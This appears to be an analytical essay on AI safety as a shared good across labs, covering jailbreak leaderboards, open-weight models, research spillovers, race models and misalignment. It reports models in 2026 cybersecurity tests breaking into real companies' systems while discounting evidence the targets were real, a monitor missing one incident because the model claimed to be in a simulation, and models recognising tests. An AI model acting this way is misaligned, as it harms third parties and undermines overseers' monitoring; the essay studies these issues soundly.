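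The figures for the two weaker models depend on the method too. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who has to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable, and they gave less credit for near-copies of the same idea. On that basis, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. The ranking of the models stays the same.

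Biology is the exception, because no jailbreak was universal there against any of the four models. The comparison therefore didn't identify a weak lab for biological weapons, perhaps the most feared kind of misuse. But an automated grader judged the answers, and a check against human judgements found that it had missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would have scored about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The share must vary between jailbreaks, since the grader also missed 27% of successes in explosives and universal jailbreaks still turned up there. Even so, it may have missed some universal jailbreaks in biology.

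FAR.AI's tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which can work especially well against the best-defended models. The tests did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped a real attacker. The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, mention a universal jailbreak that did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

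Other testers also find large differences. Claude Fable 5 scored 98 and Grok 4.5 scored 45 on an August 2026 security index from F5 Labs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures on how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, they are 5.7% and 6.2%. This gap is much narrower than the one FAR.AI found, though it is between newer models and on a different measure, and some attempts succeed even with the better model.

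A persistent attacker can have a good chance of breaking a model even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have at least a 50% chance of success after 231 attempts on the first model and six on the second. In practice, success depends heavily on skill. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants broke any model, although the contestants made 5.7 million attempts in total. Safeguards may therefore stop most individuals and still fail against the few who are skilled at breaking them.

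### A common floor

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set of common techniques can reliably get dangerous help from a model in the five domains. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure. But developers can meet it with defences that other labs have described publicly and already use, so failing shows that a developer has neglected known protections.

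Weakest-link reasoning supports this kind of measure, which requires nothing more of the labs that already do well and puts all the pressure on those that don't. FAR.AI argues that the gap persists by choice, because closing it needs no scientific breakthrough. That is probably a little too harsh on the lagging labs. Timm and colleagues themselves write that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and a lab that starts late can shorten that work but not skip it.

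Users also lose some goodwill toward a lab when its safeguards block harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. A lab that cared only about its own revenue might accept weak safeguards to avoid annoying paying customers, particularly if it expected determined attackers to find another model anyway.

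Barton-Cooper's experience suggests that at least one lab was not looking very hard. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is a single case, and it predates the model that FAR.AI tested.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders who report jailbreaks that get their models to answer weapons-related requests, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the confidentiality agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn other labs whose models have the same flaw. If risk depends on the least protected model, the lab that most needs the warning may not get it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members to share such information, but outsiders can't see how much they do.

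Comparing one model per lab can also miss the weakest route, because an attacker can choose among the ways to access a single lab's models as well as among labs. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that a lab may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers or on different platforms. It recommends that labs report on each major version separately.

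### Fraud and other common harms

A single successful misuse can cause a catastrophe, so catastrophic risk depends on whether anyone gets past any lab's safeguards. The harm from fraud, by contrast, adds up over many successful attempts. Suppose fraudsters try to use AI 1,000 times a month: 600 times with lab A's model, 300 with lab B's and 100 with lab C's, in line with each lab's number of users. Without safeguards, all 1,000 attempts succeed.

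If A blocks half the attempts on its model, 700 frauds remain, compared with 950 if C does the same. The same improvement prevents six times as many frauds at A, even if C is the most careless lab in the industry. Safety effort here is a total-effort good, with each lab's work weighted by its number of users, so a regulator with limited staff should start with the lab that has the most users.

Switching between labs weakens this result but doesn't overturn it. If half of the people whom A blocks get what they want from another lab, 850 frauds remain instead of 700. A's safeguards then prevent half as many frauds as before, but still three times as many as C's would if nobody left C. How many people switch probably depends on who they are. Someone who tries a scam on impulse may give up after one refusal, while an organised gang can keep accounts with every lab, so professional fraud is closer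 to the weakest-link case.

The labs' incentives also differ from those in the earlier total-effort examples, where A's work lowered the risk for everyone and gave B and C less reason to do their own. With misuse, losses add up, so when A prevents a fraud, C's safeguards remain as valuable as before, or become more valuable if the fraudsters move to C. Labs do too little here because the victims are mostly outside the labs, not because they free ride on each other.

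### Models that anyone can download

Unlike the models discussed so far, an open-weight model has no lab between it and its users, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, modify and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that users can remove the model's safeguards and that the developer can never recall it, as with stolen weights.

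For someone set on misuse, a capable open-weight model is much like a lab with no safeguards. FAR.AI's researchers also turned to open-weight models, though for a good purpose. They needed other models to rate their harmful requests, and closed models often refused.

How much this reduces the value of closed labs' safeguards depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general capability index to measure the gap on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

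The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be somewhat longer for cyberattacks. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range. Barry used a different index, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened again. AISI also warns that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

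### What a few months are worth

When an open-weight model reaches a dangerous capability, a closed lab's refusals no longer keep that capability from anyone able to run the model. The lab's safeguards have delayed access, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with the time.

Suppose a new capability carries a 2% chance of disaster in each month that people can use it without safeguards. Suppose also that defences make it harmless nine months after the first closed model acquires it.

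| Lag before an open-weight model has the capability | Months of unguarded access | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 16.6% |
| 3 months | 6 | 11.4% |
| 6 months | 3 | 5.9% |
| 9 months | 0 | 0% |

Each month of lag lowers the chance of disaster by nearly two percentage points. But if the defences never arrive, a six-month lag lowers the chance over ten years only from 91.1% to 90.0%. The figures in the table also depend on safeguards holding at every closed lab with the capability. If one lab's safeguards fail on the first day, the chance is 16.6% whatever the open-weight developers do. A careless closed lab can therefore do more harm than open release, because its model arrives months sooner.

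AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. For cyberattacks, much of that preparation is finding and fixing software flaws. Writing a fix is a best-shot good, since one good fix can serve every user of a program. But the fix protects only those who install it, and an intruder may need just one machine without it.

Publishing a security fix can even help attackers until users install it. In an October 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Defenders therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, which no AI lab's safeguards can do for them.

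Once an open-weight model catches up with a closed lab's model, the lab has less incentive to turn away determined, skilled users, because doing so loses customers and prevents little misuse. Refusals still stop people who lack the skill or computing power to run a large model themselves. Closed models also keep advancing, so at any moment their safeguards cover the capabilities gained in the last few months, which defenders are least prepared for.

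### The case for open release

Open release has substantial benefits. According to AISI, users can run an open model privately without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also needs the weights, including work by AISI's own staff. The power to withdraw a closed model helps protect the public, but it also puts any business built on that model at risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks.

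Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses of open models that no large company would bother to support. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. By Mozilla's count, the best open model also comes close to the leading closed model at 60% of the price. The United States considered banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it.

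Many of these benefits don't require releasing the most dangerous capabilities. For example, a model can recognise cassava disease without being useful to a hacker. The benefits are therefore a strong argument for open models in general, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of a system that can break into company networks.

A better argument for releasing powerful models is that defenders need them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The Firefox study partly supports Papadatos, at least until software makers get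 fixes to users faster.

Developers may be able to avoid part of this trade-off by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave is optimistic about this approach, which would leave little to misuse when the weights become public. It seems more promising for biological weapons, which depend on specialised knowledge, than for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

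## Safety research that other labs can use

If one developer finds a reliable way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data and publishes it, every other developer can use it. Economists call these positive externalities of research spillovers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that economists find them more often for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other kinds. Most of what safety research produces is intangible. How much safer everyone becomes depends on both what researchers find and which labs adopt it.

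### One solution or many small ones

Research is a best-shot good when one solution is enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the research needs that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed at a meeting in May. One is a shared filter that removes weapons-related material from training data. Once a good filter exists, a second one that works equally well adds little.

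Testing is closer to total effort. Casper and colleagues say benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) are constantly replaced as developers learn to game them or their models reach the top score. They also want benchmarks that measure safety in many languages. A test in Korean remains useful after someone has written one in Swahili, so each contribution adds to the others.

Even a best-shot problem can justify several attempts, because researchers don't know in advance which will work. If three labs each try a different approach with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. If all three unknowingly try the same approach, the chance is 20%, and two of them have wasted their money. Labs that keep their research plans secret can't easily avoid this duplication.

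### Research and adoption in one formula

Let M be the share of a lab's risk that the best available method removes when the lab uses it fully. Let aᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, be how fully lab i uses it. If lab i has a chance pᵢ of causing a disaster without the method, its chance with the method is pᵢ(1 − aᵢM). When labs fail independently, joint safety is

[1 − p₁(1 − a₁M)] × [1 − p₂(1 − a₂M)] × …

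Under best shot, M is the highest value that anyone's research has achieved. If small advances add up, M depends on everyone's combined research effort R, for example as M = 1 − exp(−R).

Adoption has its own aggregation rule, which depends on the risk. If attackers seek out the least protected model, protection depends mostly on the lowest aᵢ. For common frauds, it depends on the average aᵢ, weighted by each lab's number of users.

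The table gives joint risk for three labs that each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster without the method.

| Labs that fully adopt the method | Method removes 50% of a lab's risk | Method removes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| One | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| Two | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| All three | 14.3% | 3.0% |

A mediocre method that all three labs use leaves less risk than an excellent one that only its inventor uses. Research and adoption also make each other more valuable. Improving the method from 50% to 90% lowers joint risk by 3 percentage points if one lab uses it, and by 11 if all three do.

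Some risks persist because existing methods are not widely adopted, and others because no adequate method exists yet. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of children fairly mature, and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. Tests for whether an AI system might escape human control are much less mature. Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which has already made some results unreliable.

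### A provider and the firms that build on its model

Shared safety work can also change how much its users do for themselves. Tsoy models this with a language-model provider and competing firms that build on its product. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agencies' reputations. Safety training by the provider makes such errors rarer for every firm, while a firm's own training makes them rarer only in its own product.

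The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to train on. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, each firm decides how much training to add, and the firms compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms lose money from errors. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model.

Write n for the provider's safety data and k for a firm's own. The provider's data fits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own data does, so it contributes only n^ρ to each product, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A firm's losses from errors fall as the total, k + n^ρ, rises. The firm adds training until another unit saves it no more than the unit costs, which happens at some fixed total T. It therefore chooses

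k = T − n^ρ,

or zero if the provider has already contributed more than T.

Suppose errors cost a firm 100/(k + √n), and each unit of training costs 1, whether the firm or the provider does it. T is then 10. Suppose the provider also captures half of what the firms gain from its work, and n starts at 1 to represent the model's safety before any extra training. The table varies only the number of firms.

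| Number of firms | Provider's data, n | Provider's contribution to each product | Each firm's own training | Total per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 184 | 13.6 | 0 | 13.6 |

The firms cut their own training by as much as the provider contributes, so the products become no safer until the provider contributes more than 10. In this example, that requires more than 40 firms.

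The provider's work still saves money. With ten firms, it spends 5.25 and saves them a total of 15 units of training. The industry would gain most if the provider raised n to 25, which would cost 24 and save the firms 40. The provider stops well short of that because it captures only half of the savings. Its underinvestment makes safety more expensive but, in this range, does not change how safe the products are.

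A subsidy to the provider therefore makes the products safer only where the firms have stopped doing any safety training of their own. If a government paid half of the provider's costs, the provider would raise n to 25, but the ten firms would cut back and the total would stay at 10. If it paid half of the firms' costs instead, the total would rise to 14.1.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. The exact offset also depends on the assumption that the provider's training substitutes for the firms' own. A free tool for finding hidden flaws in a model might instead lead a lab to do more safety work, because its staff could fix problems they previously couldn't see. The result is therefore most relevant to funders who pay for work that labs already do for commercial reasons.

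### Why labs keep findings to themselves

A lab that publishes a safety method gives up an advantage, since its rivals can offer equally safe products without paying for the research. Whether it gains overall depends largely on who would be harmed by a failure. Suppose one of the three labs in the earlier example has the method that removes 90% of a lab's risk, and values avoiding a disaster at 100. If both rivals would adopt the method, publishing it would lower joint risk from 19.8% to 3.0%, which is worth about 17 to the lab. It should publish unless secrecy is worth more than that. But if a failure would hurt only the lab responsible, publishing doesn't protect the inventor and may lose it customers.

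Casper and colleagues use the term "area of mutual interest" for research that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage. They compare this sharing to Boeing and Airbus's cooperation on aviation safety. Their examples include tests for dangerous capabilities, standards for managing risk, and thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Labs have less reason to share methods that also make a model more reliable in daily use, because customers pay for reliability.

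Many safety methods both reduce risk and make AI systems more useful. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. Better alignment can prevent accidents, but it also makes a system more useful and may attract more investment in capabilities. OpenAI first used human feedback to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only later trained it to be harmless. A tester of the early version reported that it did its best to satisfy every request, however heinous.

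Guest and colleagues suggest sharing findings that could speed up capabilities only with groups that work on reducing AI risk, perhaps through government safety institutes. This limits the danger but also the benefit, since the labs left out may be the ones that most need the findings. Blomquist and colleagues point out that countries might also keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone.

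### When labs use up the extra safety

A method that every lab adopts may still fail to lower risk if labs respond by building more powerful and dangerous systems. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) present an interactive model of this problem in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how it works. In the model, labs trade off safety against performance, and a breakthrough lets them have more safety at any given level of performance. But competition pushes them to use some or all of the gain to increase performance.

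A simple contest between two labs can produce a complete offset. Each lab picks a performance level s between 0 and 1, and its chance of winning the market is its share of the two labs' combined performance. If it wins, it has a chance rs of causing a disaster that wipes out its gains, where r is the danger of each unit of performance. Lab 1's expected payoff, as a share of the prize, is

s₁/(s₁ + s₂) × (1 − rs₁).

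In equilibrium, both labs raise their performance until the risk reaches one third, or until they can go no higher.

| Danger per unit of performance, r | Performance each lab chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% |

Halving the danger from 0.8 to 0.4 leads the labs to raise performance, which gives customers a better product but leaves the risk unchanged. Once the labs reach the highest performance they can manage, further safety improvements lower the risk. If both labs had ignored the risk of disaster from the start, they would already have been at full performance, and the same halving would have cut the risk from 80% to 40%. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes that safety improvements may help most when labs are careless, because careful labs still have room to raise performance.

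Whether riskier behaviour cancels the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough depends on how the contest works. Modeling Cooperation notes that with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, riskier behaviour usually cancels only part of the benefit. In some versions of the model, a breakthrough even increases total risk, but this requires two restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice.

Better safety can also lead a lab to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Suppose a release is worth 10 to the lab, and an accident would cost the lab 50 and the public 950. The lab releases the system if the chance of an accident is below 20%, but the lab and the public together benefit only if the chance is below 1%. Research that lowers the chance from 25% to 15% therefore leads the lab to release a system with an expected cost to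 the public of 142.5.

Stopping the research would not solve this, because getting from 15% to below 1% requires more research. Guest and colleagues instead recommend rules that bring the risk a lab may accept closer to what society would accept, such as licences that let a regulator block a release. They also want fewer actors to be able to release dangerous systems unilaterally.

Faster safety research may not stop a race either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger grows with how far the best AI system is ahead of it. Racing at full speed remains an equilibrium for two labs even if safety research advances almost as fast as they do. But faster research still delays the danger. If both labs race at a speed of 1, the gap grows by 0.5 a year when safety research moves at 0.5, and by only 0.01 a year when it moves at 0.99.

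Another objection is that visible accidents lead companies and governments to take AI risk seriously, so research that prevents small accidents might weaken support for measures against large ones. Guest and colleagues worry similarly that alignment work could create a false sense of security. The concern is reasonable for quick fixes that hide a problem without solving it. It is a weaker argument against safety research in general, because accidents harm people and may not lead to good policy. Warnings are also not scarce, since Casper and colleagues report a steep rise in misuse over the past year. Some researchers produce warnings without the harm, for example by deliberately creating a misaligned model in the lab to study how it fails.

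### Grants, prizes and joint projects

Public grants are the usual way to fund research whose costs come early and whose benefits go largely to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes them as essential, though it also suggests that a mutual insurer owned by AI companies could fund joint research. In 2023 Guest and colleagues pointed to programmes at the US National Science Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They advised public funders to favour work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it makes AI more useful, because companies already pay for usefulness. Tsoy's result supports the same advice, since a grant for work that labs would have done anyway may only save them money.

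Funding a method that every lab can use is different from subsidising a lab because it seems careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that subsidising safety-conscious developers does not reliably increase safety unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

A prize pays only for success, so it suits problems where one solution is enough and judges can recognise it. If an attempt costs 10 and has a 20% chance of success, a researcher with no other reason to try needs a prize of at least 50, and must fund the attempt first. A grant provides the money up front but also pays for failures. The rewards that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for reported jailbreaks work like small prizes, and a company can easily check whether a jailbreak works. A claim to have made a model with no hidden aims would be much harder to judge. A prize also needs to require publication,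 or the sponsor may be paying for a method that only one lab can use.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a technology race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They find that, in several scenarios, rewarding developers who follow safety measures can speed up development while keeping their choices safe. This is good if the measures work, but less so if fast development is itself dangerous.

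Joint research can prevent labs from duplicating one another's work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project modelled partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. The paper's main concerns were that labs might not grant enough access and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the labs. If those researchers were equally productive in both places, moving them would make more research public without changing the total. But they would probably achieve less without good access to the newest models.

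The leading American labs have begun to cooperate directly. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the talks had gone on for several weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for an exemption from competition law.

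According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to create a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would probably do more for adoption than for research. In the earlier example, if two labs already use the method that removes 90% of a lab's risk, persuading the third to adopt it lowers joint risk from 11.8% to 3.0%. But the body might not reach the labs that most need persuading. SpaceXAI, whose model had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's July comparison, is not one of the three companies.

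## Misaligned systems

Much of the safety research that labs might share aims to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. Unlike theft and misuse, misalignment can cause harm that nobody wanted. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe several forms of misalignment. In specification gaming, a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well during training, then pursues other goals once it is in use and capable enough to get away with it.

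An aligned system can still be dangerous. Guest and colleagues point out that a system that faithfully serves a malicious developer is aligned by their definition. This section is about developers who mean well but fail to align their systems.

How one lab's safety effort affects the joint risk depends on where misalignment comes from and whether anyone could stop a misaligned system. Labs might fail independently, they might fail together because of shared flaws, or one lab's well-aligned system might protect everyone from the other labs' systems. The comparison below takes the labs' capabilities as given and does not consider how fast they advance.

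### The test incidents of 2026

During cybersecurity tests, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into the systems of real organisations unconnected to the tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise run by an outside contractor, Irregular. Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) describes a similar error by Meta's testing partner. Anthropic found four such incidents among its own tests, in which the models had been told they had no internet access.

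Google and Anthropic classify their incidents differently. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the incident was not misalignment, that Gemini stopped after determining that the systems were real, and that the companies suffered no damage. Anthropic at first also described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that its models had been misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and took harmful actions to complete their tasks.

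Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting its models from various points in the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, behaved much the same when given clearer signs that it was attacking real systems, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the real incident but carried on in most of the reruns. This is a reason to doubt Google's more reassuring conclusion, since a model that stopped once might not usually stop.

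In these incidents, however, Anthropic's models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, and Anthropic found no sign that they hid evidence, worked with other agents or pursued goals of their own. The incidents are therefore good evidence that current models sometimes ignore limits their developers want them to respect, but they provide little evidence about the chance of a treacherous turn.

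### If each lab guards only against its own systems

*AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems*, a blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers what would happen if nine labs built safe systems and a tenth built an unsafe one. Suppose each of the nine careful labs has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and the tenth has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 10.8%. Eliminating the risk at all nine careful labs would lower it only to 10%, while reducing the tenth lab's risk to 0.1% would lower it to 1%.

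This calculation assumes that misalignment results from each lab's own decisions, that one misaligned system could harm everyone, and that no other lab could stop it.

Some evidence suggests that a lab's own decisions matter. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training made models less prone to the biased reasoning it had seen in the incidents. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, so they could behave better or worse in a real incident. All the models compared also came from one lab, so the results do not show that different labs fail independently.

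The 2026 incidents provide much less support for the assumption that one system could harm everyone. Breaking into a few companies is serious but far from a global disaster. A misaligned system would need much greater abilities, or control over something much more important, to cause one.

### Whether aligned systems could stop misaligned ones

The same blog post suggests that the only defence against a misaligned AI system may be other AI systems. If so, alignment could be a best-shot good. Suppose three labs each have an independent 10% chance of building a dangerously misaligned system. If any one failure leads to disaster, the risk of disaster is 27.1%. If one aligned system could stop the others, disaster would require all three labs to fail, and the risk would be 0.1%.

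A less optimistic version is that only the leading lab's system is powerful enough to stop the others. Suppose that this system, if aligned, prevents 90% of the disasters its rivals' systems would otherwise cause, and that nobody can stop it if it is misaligned. The joint risk is then

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)² = 11.8%.

| Change | Joint risk |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| The leader halves its own risk to 5% | 6.9% |
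| One rival halves its own risk to 5% | 11.3% |

The same cut in risk helps eleven times as much at the leading lab as at a rival. If this account is right, a regulator should worry most about the lab with the most powerful system, even if other labs are equally careless or somewhat more so.

The defence depends on noticing the misaligned system in time. According to the blog post, such a system might be extremely good at deception and carry out plans over years or decades. In one hypothetical scenario from the post, a country comes to rely on an unsafe system for much of its government but refuses to admit international inspectors. Even with well-aligned systems of their own, other countries might be unable to find the problem or do anything about it.

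In Anthropic's tests of its own monitors, the new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real consequences.

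Even the successes may not carry over to a rival's systems. Anthropic can read its own models' reasoning, inspect their inner workings and shut them down. It also knew what it was looking for when it ran these tests, yet it had still overlooked one incident from January until August. A lab monitoring a competitor's model would usually see only what the model did in the outside world, perhaps after it had begun to cause damage.

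A leading lab could also protect others by setting an example. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Amodei argues that a lab can raise the bar for the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that it has much more influence if it is at the frontier. This helps only if rivals improve their own safety efforts in response, and they can learn from the leader only what it knows how to do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach looks good if alignment is difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if alignment is much harder than those methods can handle.

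### When labs fail together

Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues contributed to the 2026 incidents involving Gemini and other labs' models. It said it had notified the labs in late July and had since fixed all the known issues on its side. One contractor's fixes therefore made tests safer for several competing labs.

But the open connection only made the incidents possible, and the models still had to use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a contractor's mistake cannot explain that case. Models at several labs may share a tendency to pursue a task too aggressively, perhaps because the labs train them in similar ways. The incidents alone cannot establish this, since they do not show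 how often other models had the same opportunity and did not use it. Anthropic searched its own training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Labs could also all make the same mistake at about the same time if they rely on similar tests and reach the same scale within a few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

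The effect of a shared flaw is easiest to see if each lab's total risk stays fixed. Suppose there is a chance c that a flaw in common methods makes all three labs' systems dangerous. Each lab also has an independent chance d of introducing a dangerous flaw of its own. If each lab's total risk is 10%, then

(1 − c)(1 − d) = 0.9.

If one misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster, the joint risk is

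1 − (1 − c)(1 − d)³.

If c is 5%, for example, d is 5.3% and the joint risk is 19.2%. The table also shows how much two kinds of safety effort would help, and what the risk would be if one aligned lab could stop the others.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Joint risk if one failure is enough | The same, after one lab removes its own flaws | The same, after all labs fix the shared flaw | Joint risk if one aligned lab can stop the others |
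|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.1% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 19.2% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 13.9% | 12.0% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

As more of the risk comes from a flaw that labs share, a lab does less to reduce it by working only on its own flaws, and a fix that every lab adopts becomes more effective.

Correlation between failures has opposite effects in the second and last columns. If any one failure is enough, correlation lowers the joint risk, as in the earlier example of three labs at 5%. If aligned systems can stop misaligned ones, correlation raises the joint risk, because a shared flaw also misaligns the systems that would have stopped the others. A plan that relies on one lab's AI to contain another's therefore depends on one of the two being aligned, or at least on the two being misaligned for different reasons.

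This complicates the case for sharing alignment methods. Suppose a new training method cuts each lab's risk of failure from 10% to 6%, but any remaining failure affects all three labs at once. If one failure would cause a disaster, universal adoption lowers the risk of disaster from 27.1% to 6%. If one lab's aligned system could have stopped the others' misaligned ones, adoption raises the risk from 0.1% to 6%. Sharing still looks like the better choice while nobody has shown that aligned systems can stop misaligned ones, but keeping different methods for checking models at each lab has some value.

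### Why the risk may be low for now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

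The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review covers only one lab, but its explanation for the low risk could apply to other labs whose models have similar limits.

The reason matters because growing capabilities can raise the risk even if no lab becomes more careless. Suppose each of three labs has a 20% chance of building a misaligned system, and such a system has a 1% chance of being able to cause a disaster. Each lab's risk is then 0.2%, and the joint risk is 0.6% if failures are independent. If growing capabilities raise the 1% to 50%, each lab's risk rises to 10% and the joint risk to 27.1%.

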